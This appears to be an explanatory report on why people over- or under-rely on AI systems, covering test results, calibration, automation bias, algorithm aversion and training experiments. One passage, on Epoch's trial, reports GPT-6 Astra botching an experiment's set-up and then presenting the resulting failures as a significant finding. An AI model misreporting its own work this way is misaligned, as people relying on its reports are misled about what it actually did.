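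An agency that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it in this way, but it can run the old and new versions on a few hundred past cases with known answers and list the ones that only the new version gets wrong. If most of those are claims from the self-employed, the staff need to know before the new version goes live.

### Test results and conditions of use

Few users see enough outcomes to learn on their own which cases a system gets wrong, so they depend on testers and suppliers. A good test shows the error rate for each type of case before anyone has acted on a wrong output. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers give users short statements of how a system performs on particular subgroups of cases.

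Tests provide much weaker evidence about types of case that were rare in them. Suppose a test included eight claimants with two jobs and the software got all eight right. If its true error rate on such claims were 31%, it would still get all eight right about one time in 20, so the test can't rule out an error rate of nearly a third. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such claims without a mistake. A high score on simplified tasks is also weak evidence that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of office work and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could do such jobs from start to finish.

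Conditions of use describe the cases for which the developer built and tested a system, such as printed documents in English or aerial photographs in daylight. In a 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require a standard "model card" before the military buys an AI system. The card would list the tests performed, representative training data, known failures and appropriate uses. This would give a commander grounds to refuse to use the system for an unsuitable task. But a list of approved conditions doesn't show how fast performance falls outside them, and an operator may not notice when conditions are no longer within the approved range, for example when haze thickens gradually over a search area.

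### Reported confidence

Test results describe groups of cases, but many systems also attach a confidence figure to each output. Engineers call these figures calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so that 95% of the outputs marked "95%" are correct.

Calibrated confidence scores aren't necessarily useful. If the benefits software marked all 1,000 summaries "95%" and 950 were correct, its scores would be perfectly calibrated overall but wouldn't help staff choose which files to read. A more useful system would show about 50% for people with two jobs and 97% for everyone else. An office can check which kind of system it has by grouping past outputs by confidence, counting the errors in each group, and repeating the count for each important type of claim.

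Confidence figures are least dependable on unfamiliar cases. ARI warns that a targeting algorithm trained on one theatre of war will produce confident but wrong outputs in another. Some interfaces withhold an answer when confidence is low, but that safeguard fails if confidence stays high when it should drop. Language models can also express confidence in words, but a phrase such as "I am certain" is part of the generated text, and an office should check it against actual results just as it would a number.

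### The local record

An office's own results reflect its mix of cases, its staff and the way they use the software. These results can reveal a serious weakness quickly. If the software fails on half of all claims from people with two jobs, the chance that it gets eight such claims in a row right is 1 in 256. Smaller differences take much longer to detect, and telling a 3% error rate from a 6% one takes hundreds of cases.

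The record can also be one-sided. Appeals mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because claimants whom the office wrongly pays have little reason to complain. If officers check only the summaries that look odd, they will miss errors in those that look normal. The office therefore needs someone to reread a random sample of all files. Records from before an update describe a version of the system that the office no longer uses.

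### Unfamiliar cases and old data

A machine-learning system works best on cases that resemble the examples it learned from. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. Conditions can also change in the place where a system is already used, which the National Academies committee calls concept drift. For example, a new benefit rule can produce claims unlike any in the training data, or an enemy can start hiding vehicles in a new way.

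ARI goes further and argues that neither operators nor current systems can reliably identify such failures as they happen. The Houston example is only an illustration, and the size of the drop in performance will vary by system. Users can still watch for changes that the software may not register, such as a new form, region or sensor. Each is a reason to check more outputs until the office has some results from the new conditions.

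Old input data causes a different problem, because the model may be working perfectly. An image classifier could correctly identify a barracks in a three-year-old photograph, although the building has since become a clinic. Its confidence would be high because the photograph does show a barracks. Rerunning the software or having a second analyst check the same photograph would repeat the mistake. The user has to know the photograph's date and get a newer one. Outdated target data can have grave consequences, as at Minab in Iran.

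A surprising output may come from bad data or from information the operator lacks. The National Academies committee points out that people may distrust an AI system because it acts on a wider range of information than they have. An operator who can see which sources went into an output, and how old they are, has a better chance of working out which it is.

### What changes with language models

Language models make all of this harder. A junior clerk's confusion about a file often shows in the writing, but a language model's garbled summary can be as polished as a correct one. The same prompt can also produce a right answer one time and a wrong one another time, and players in the assembly-line game found this sporadic kind of error harder to learn.

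An AI model's ability also varies by task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that index at its release, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A manager who used the overall score to choose a model for programmers would have picked the one that was weaker at software engineering.

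Epoch has also tested models on its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and roughly the background information a new employee would get, but only one attempt and no human help. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average.

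That does not mean that 65% of the work was ready to use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a human had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed this, because the mistake was in the set-up.

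In November, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capability index, so a leading score on such an index does not guarantee that an employer would accept a model's work.

These results come from a few tasks at one research organisation, and a ministry's tasks and standards would differ. Most officials can also correct a model and ask it to try again. Even so, the comparison gives a rough idea of where models make mistakes in office work. An official has more reason to check a model's judgement of what matters in a report than its arithmetic.

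Knowledge of what an AI system can do goes out of date quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Staff who had learned earlier in the year to redo every AI-made chart would now be wasting their time. By 11 November, less than three weeks after the October results, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported a record index score for Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*.

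New versions can also bring back old faults. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that OpenAI's latest model solved extremely hard problems but often misinterpreted what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was gone. This is one commentator's assessment, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. If he is right, the update resembles the one that hurt players in the assembly-line game, and people who had stopped checking whether the model had interpreted their request correctly would need to resume checking.

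### Pfaff's case for fit over reliability

Test scores and error rates depend on someone eventually being able to tell whether an output was right. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that nobody can do this for much military planning. Pfaff, who directs research at the US Army War College, accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies vehicles or summarises reports. But a plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed by luck, and an assessment of enemy intent may remain in dispute after the war.

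He therefore proposes that commanders judge whether the people, software and procedures together suit the environment in which they operate. He calls this "fit" and divides it into three parts:

- **Representational fit** is whether the system detects the relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly, at an acceptable cost in effort.
- **Inferential fit** is whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action.
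- **Output and adaptive fit** is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback leads the team to revise its view.

Commanders would assess all three repeatedly during an operation and look for signs that the team's understanding was diverging from what was happening. Pfaff compares this to how soldiers already judge a combat unit, by how it works as a whole rather than by each part alone.

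The experiments on updates support Pfaff on one important point, because teams sometimes did worse with a more accurate Marvin. But the researchers could show this only because each object had a correct label and each player had a score. Pfaff's article is conceptual and reports no trials of his three tests.

Pfaff also divides questions with answers too sharply from questions without them. A plan contains many claims that staff can check, such as the weight a bridge will bear or the fuel a convoy needs. Staff can also score forecasts, even though they are uncertain. If software makes 100 forecasts that each give a 70% chance of the enemy moving within two days, about 70 of them should come true. Judgments about intent are harder to score because the enemy reacts to what it sees, and a commander may face only a few comparable decisions in a campaign. Pfaff's objection holds for those decisions,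 but staff can still use ordinary tests to check much of what goes into them.

Inferential fit has a particular weakness when the software is a language model. Pfaff wants explanations that don't rest on spurious correlations, but a commander can't tell from the text whether one does. She can see whether it is plausible and coherent, but language models are very good at writing text that is both. GPT-6 Astra's account of its failed experimental runs might well have passed this test.

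Pfaff also repeats an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Whether that is true depends on how often the system is wrong and how many of its errors people miss. If a system is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 outputs and its users miss 80% of the errors, eight errors go unnoticed. A system that is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 outputs would be safer only if its users missed fewer than 8% of its errors. Some users might be that vigilant, but they would spend far more time checking.

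Armed forces could test adaptive fit in exercises. Several staffs would receive the same scenario, some with the AI system and some without. Halfway through, the organisers would introduce evidence that the original picture of the enemy was wrong, and time how long each staff took to change its plan. If the staffs with AI took longer, the commander would have good reason to keep the system out of planning, even if it identified vehicles well.

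## Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

People can know how often a system fails, and even on which cases, and still accept its wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, gives examples. Clinicians accepted software's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% ended with drugs the patient did not need. Radiologists at every level of experience misclassified mammograms when a supposed AI program suggested the wrong answer. Other people reject software that is right, often for different reasons.

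### Attention and the effort of checking

When a system is nearly always right, checking it seldom turns up an error. An officer who checks every summary from a 99% accurate tool against its source file reads about a hundred files for each error she finds, and the other 99 give her reason to think the checking was unnecessary. She shifts her attention to work where it makes a visible difference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found this complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention.

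People seem to over-rely on automation more when it performs steadily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes an earlier review which found that people made significantly more errors with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. When accuracy varies, users keep seeing that the system can fail.

Paying less attention to a reliable system is often sensible. It becomes a bias when people check less than the remaining errors justify, and the older experiments do little to show where that point is. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, started from 890 papers and found 40 that met its criteria. Few of the 40 reported whether people with automation made significantly more errors than people without it.

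Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, had mostly held that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, where the answers were hard to verify. So a benefits officer working on one claim without interruptions is still at risk if checking an AI summary means comparing forty pages of letters and payslips.

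Workload and time pressure are often blamed for overreliance on automation, and Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier work in which both increased reliance. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither harder tasks nor interruptions affected reliance. Participants prescribed drugs using software meant to warn them of dangerous prescriptions. They missed errors when the software gave no alert, and between 52% and 66% of them, depending on the condition, made a commission error by acting on a false alert. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the software would have been a poor remedy.

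How much people check may explain these results better than how busy they are. When prescribing software was on the screen, fewer people opened the relevant drug references, and those who spent a smaller share of their time looking at the information made more errors. A heavy workload causes errors by leaving less time for checks, but people also skip checks when they have time for them.

### Seeing the answer first

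Receiving an answer also changes how a person uses the evidence. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* describes an experiment in which radiologists and less specialised physicians examined X-rays with AI advice. The less specialised physicians trusted the advice more than the radiologists did and could not reliably filter out inaccurate advice. The researchers attributed this to physicians testing the diagnosis they were given instead of searching for original evidence.

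How well people test an answer depends on what they look for. Suppose an AI summary tells a benefits officer that an applicant resigned. She opens the file and finds a letter in which he asks about his last day and his final pay. The letter fits a resignation, so she stops, although it fits a redundancy equally well. If she had started with the file, she might have gone on to look for the reason he left.

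Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. According to Romeo and Conti, people who are sure of their own judgement and understand little about AI may over-rely on AI advice that matches their views and under-rely on advice that would have corrected them. Some officials also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

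Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice probably also affects what experiments find. In the hotel-review experiment and in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people gave their own answer first, and they switched to a correct AI answer only about a third of the time. The people judging used-car prices saw the advice along with the listing and agreed with it in about 70% of decisions. The tasks were different, and the people judging car prices would have given some of the same answers without the advice. Still, an agency that wants to know which error its staff will make should test them in the order they will follow on the job.

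### Explanations that persuade

If people accept too much AI advice, an obvious remedy is to have the system explain its reasons so that they can spot bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of this idea, with 1,626 participants. Earlier studies had reported that explanations helped, but in those studies the AI was far better than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would raise their scores. This study instead used cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

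Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others saw those plus an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or sentences that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, the researchers supplied a short written argument. People judging reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right. The AI was right 84% of the time, so they could not earn the bonus by copying it.

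On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than people or the AI alone. When highlights were added as an explanation, they were right 88% of the time. No form of explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing the confidence figure. Explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out in the average.

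An AI's explanation can be accurate and still lead a reader to accept a wrong answer, because it draws attention away from the part that matters. Suppose a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment. The AI calls it positive and highlights the praise. The reader checks the highlighted sentence, sees that it is positive, and never reads the ending. Similarly, a benefits summary that cites page 4 can lead a reader to miss an important letter on page 12.

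Bansal and colleagues tried to keep people from accepting wrong AI advice by also highlighting the evidence for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. The researchers suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to a human, so participants learned to discount the AI. This is a guess made after the fact, but it fits the other evidence that explanations help people spot errors they could have recognised without one.

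The logic questions are the closest to what a language model now does. The researchers wrote an argument for every possible answer, so participants whose AI was wrong saw a competent case for a false conclusion, which a chatbot can now produce on demand. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 experiments published up to April 2025, also conclude that explanations often fail to improve accuracy, and that technical or oversimplified ones can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains with explanations in studies of generative AI, which is consistent with this conclusion because agreeing with the model more often helps when it is usually right.

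### After people see an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as business school admissions officers and predict from real application data how well past students had done. A statistical model did the same task more accurately than the participants.

The first study split 361 people at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they turned out, another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the outcomes, a third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and each forecast that came close enough earned a dollar.

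People who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the result in four more studies. In one, people chose between the model and an anonymous earlier participant, so vanity about their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. They argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. A driver may stop using a satnav that sends her into a traffic jam, though she would forgive herself for the same wrong turn.

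People may reject useful algorithms partly because they expect perfect forecasts when none are available. A model whose forecasts are off by ten percentiles for many students looks bad to people who don't check how far off the alternative is. People may also reject an algorithm because they have to accept its forecasts entirely or not use it at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

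People do not generally dislike algorithms, despite what the name "algorithm aversion" suggests. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They measured weight by how far people moved from a first estimate towards the advice. For example, someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%. People gave too little weight to all advice, but they discounted advice from algorithms less.

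The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues thought that people might trust an algorithm they had no experience with, and in their studies people lost trust after watching it err. Early enthusiasm for a new tool among an agency's staff is therefore a poor guide to how they will treat it once they have seen it make a mistake.

People's willingness to use an AI system also depends on the job they give it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three chatbot advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. People rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices when the task was to consult one, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. When choosing which to consult, they most often picked the adviser that argued from their own values, even though it recommended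 the option those values counted against. These dilemmas have no correct answers, so the refusals aren't errors, and some reluctance to hand over a personal decision is reasonable. But the study suggests that people's willingness to take a language model's advice is a poor guide to whether they will let it act for them.

### Confidence and professional standing

People are right to reject advice when they know better. Rejecting it becomes a mistake when they overestimate their own accuracy, and most people have no record of how often their judgements are right, so they may not notice. An officer who has decided claims for twenty years has heard about the few decisions that went to appeal, but she has probably never learned how many of the others were wrong.

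Expertise can make this worse. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on algorithmic forecasts and performed worse as a result. This seems to conflict with the X-ray experiment, where the specialists' greater caution looks like an advantage. The quality of the advice may explain the difference, since an expert's readiness to reject advice helps when the advice is poor but hurts when it is better than the expert's own judgment.

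People judge professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a colleague, according to work that Dietvorst and colleagues cite. A doctor or an intelligence analyst who expects this has a reason to ignore the software even when it is accurate. Some professionals also object to algorithms because they think an algorithm cannot properly consider an individual case. The evidence that these concerns cause people to reject correct advice is weaker than the evidence that seeing an algorithm err does. An expert who overrides a system may be defending her status, or she may simply believe she is right.

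### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on these questions in a military setting. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

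Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, and on average got just over half right. They then completed ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with either ten or seven seconds to answer and some features partly or wholly hidden. After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The researchers also randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct. In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

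People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often for the human when the advisers were well tested, and for the AI when the advisers were half-tested. They also switched three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. People who got every practice round wrong switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every practice round right. The description of the AI's testing had little effect on people who generally distrusted AI, but considerably more on those who trusted it.

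The best-known result links people's use of AI advice to what they already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, experience with AI or programming, and familiarity from news and friends into a single index. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index changed their answers in response to AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners learn enough to feel confident but too little to see what they are missing. On this reading, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

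The rise in the middle is fairly certain, since the raw averages also show it. The fall is less certain. Under the published coefficients, the curve reaches 16% only at an index of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the figure would be about 19%. Very few people scored near the top, and only 25 out of 9,016 answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

The best-informed people switched about as often as the least informed, so the switching rate alone can't show that one group was well calibrated and the other averse to AI. Four of the eight kinds of advice were wrong by design, so following all of it would have been no better than chance. An appendix gives more direct evidence. Among people who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. The share that corrected a mistake rose from around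 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased.

This result rules out the assumption that any familiarity with AI makes people more careful, but it does not show that a short course on AI makes people's judgment worse. The researchers did not teach the participants about AI, and people who know more about AI also differ in other ways from people who know less. The survey also dates from 2022, before chatbots were in common use, so people with average knowledge of AI today were introduced to it very differently.

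### Why "be sceptical" can trade one error for the other

Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI are separate problems, and the same person can have both. She may accept wrong advice because she didn't check it, and reject right advice because she had already made up her mind. Teaching her to doubt AI more might help with the first problem, but it won't help with the second.

Suppose an officer receives 1,000 summaries, 900 right and 100 wrong. She accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so she rejects 90 right summaries and accepts 60 wrong ones. Her manager then tells the whole office to be sceptical of AI. The warning doesn't help her tell which summaries are wrong, so she doubts all of them more. If her sensitivity stays at a *d′* of about 1.03, she might now accept 78% of the right summaries and 40% of the wrong ones.

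| | Right summaries rejected | Wrong summaries accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| After the warning | 198 | 40 | 238 |

She avoids accepting 20 wrong summaries but newly rejects 108 right ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong summary does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true in weapons targeting, but it probably isn't in a benefits office, where a needless rejection can mean a wrongful refusal or a wrongful payment. The outcome is better if she reads the file when she has doubts instead of rejecting the summary, but she needs time to do that.

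In practice, people can also make one of the two errors less often without making the other more often. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to West Point cadets, who followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as similar members of the public but rejected right advice just as often.

A more specific warning would have helped the benefits office more. If the manager had said that the software mixes up employers when a claimant has two jobs, the officer could have read those files closely and handled the others as before.

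## What training changes, according to experiments

Training ranges from a one-sentence warning that a system makes mistakes to a 20-hour course on AI. It also includes exercises that let people experience the mistakes, lessons on where they occur, and practice with feedback. It isn't safe to assume that any of these helps. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Researchers' attempts to improve reliance, by whatever method, succeeded in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

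### Telling people that a system makes mistakes

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students use a simplified flight simulator. Some students had an automated aid that announced events they had to respond to. The researchers told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Despite this warning, they responded to only 59% of the events the aid missed, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. They also followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions.

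In a follow-up, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. These participants made fewer commission errors than the others, but no fewer omission errors, which happen when the system gives no advice for them to doubt.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a language model instructed to change their political views. Some participants saw a brief warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Their views moved about half as much as other participants' views, and their trust in generative AI in general did not fall significantly.

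The effect is large for so little effort, but the model was trying to persuade people in every conversation, so resisting it counted as success. With software that is usually right, the same doubt would lead an analyst to reject a lot of accurate information.

### Letting people experience the mistakes

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared being told about software failures with experiencing them in training. In the experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults. The researchers told everyone that the software could be wrong, but only some people encountered wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

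Most people checked too little, but those who had experienced failures checked more. When the software later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The experiment was too small to show that the training prevented commission errors (following wrong advice), though it did reduce the under-checking that leads to them.

Staged failures can also lead trainees to badly overestimate how often a tool fails, for example if it errs once in 50 outputs in normal use but five times in ten during the exercise. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon a good algorithm after watching it err, so a trainer who plants errors should also show how the tool compares with people doing the same work unaided.

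### Teaching where a system fails

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that automatically produces lessons on which cases a system gets wrong. "Onboarding" here means the instruction people receive before they start using a system.

The method needs cases with known answers and records of how people decide them with and without the AI. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then writes a short description of each group, such as highways at night with no cars. The program looks for cases outside the group that seem to fit the description and cases inside the group that don't, and has the model rewrite the description to make it more precise.

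Each lesson begins with one case from the group. The trainee answers it, with the AI's answer on screen, and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the description of the whole group, sees how accurate people and the AI are on those cases, and gets a recommendation to use or ignore the AI for them. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the first, people decided whether blurred photographs of roads showed a traffic light. Each condition had 50 people, and each person judged 20 photographs. In the second task, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model.

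| | Traffic lights, % correct | Exam questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI, after practice and feedback only | 80.4 | not tested |
| People with AI and a recommendation on each case, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more photograph in 20. The gain was barely statistically significant. Every group had already seen a summary of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. For example, the summary stated that the AI was right 90% of the time when a photograph contained more than five traffic lights but only 62% of the time when it contained one to four. So the experiment measured what lessons add to a good summary, which is a harder test than comparing lessons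 with no information.

After the lessons, people pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of photographs, up from 16.5% before, so the lessons did not simply make them warier. A general warning would probably have lowered that percentage.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations had already shown people when not to rely on it, because the model often wrote that it could not answer. The AI also scored 20 points higher than people working alone, so they had little to add by overriding it.

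The best evidence here on whether people need the lesson or just the practice comes from participants who had only practice and feedback. They answered example cases and learned whether they and the AI were right, but never read a description of the group each case belonged to. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the 77.2% scored by people who had no lessons. But it wasn't clearly worse than the 82.6% scored by people who had the lesson, because a gap of about two points between groups of this size could easily be chance. A different algorithm had also chosen their examples. Well-chosen practice cases may provide most of the benefit, with the written rules adding little.

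### Courses in AI literacy

AI literacy courses teach how AI systems work, where they tend to fail and how to question their output. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) measured both what pupils did after a two-hour workshop and what they said about themselves.

The pupils were 13 to 15 years old and attended a French middle school. In the workshop they discussed faults in chatbot answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer and revising prompts that did not. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers offered a ready-made prompt for each problem but did not tell the pupils that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

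Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not. They accepted 74.4% of the good prompts, compared with 79.2%. In signal detection terms, these rates give a *d′* of about 0.62 with the workshop and 0.38 without it. The pupils therefore seem to have become better at telling good prompts from bad, as well as more reluctant to accept either, though the difference in discrimination could be due to chance. When they accepted a poor prompt, the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The workshop group's final answers were modestly better.

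The comparison has weaknesses. Whole classes went into one group or the other according to the timetable. Twenty-seven pupils who attended the workshop were absent for the test, and 19 others did not finish, which left 76 in the workshop group and 40 in the comparison group. If the absent pupils were weaker than average, the results overstate the workshop's effect.

The pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. This is a problem for many training programmes, because a questionnaire is the cheapest way to evaluate them. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their scores on objective tests.

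In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards, they rated their own AI literacy higher than a comparison group of 133 did (55.2 points versus 51.4). But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because the comparison group's material also covered the limits of AI. A survey of only the role-players would have made the fall in trust look like an effect of the role-play.

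People who misjudge their own ability will also misjudge when to override a system, so training that improved self-assessment would help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested a related idea on 704 people, some of whom received feedback meant to make them reflect on their own thinking while they worked with a language model. The feedback reduced how much of the thinking they left to the model, but it did not appear to improve their self-assessment. When all the participants predicted their scores on a final test of six questions, those who had received the feedback underestimated themselves by 0.60 questions on average, compared with 0.53 for those who had used the AI without it. The feedback also did not significantly improve how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

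### Doctors who had taken a course

Doctors who took the longest course in these experiments, which lasted 20 hours, still followed bad advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed the course, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

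Doctors given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. They named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. These averages include the three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 23 points on the patients they affected. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of doctors in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

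The trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't make doctors immune, but it can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 23 points on the affected patients, or 40. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 doctors in that trial had also taken a course.

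A later trial found that trained doctors could do better with more information on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training again diagnosed six patients, with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings added to the doctors' general training in evaluating AI output by marking which recommendations to look at again.

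### The West Point comparison

The most widely reported evidence on military training comes from the United States Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets who were taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment for a little course credit. The cadets did the aircraft task from Horowitz and Kahn's survey of nine countries, in which people could change their answer after receiving advice. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in that survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

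The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture, and only those with advice from an AI.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Share who followed wrong advice, adjusted, wrong-advice rounds only | 18.2% | 8.3% |
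| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |

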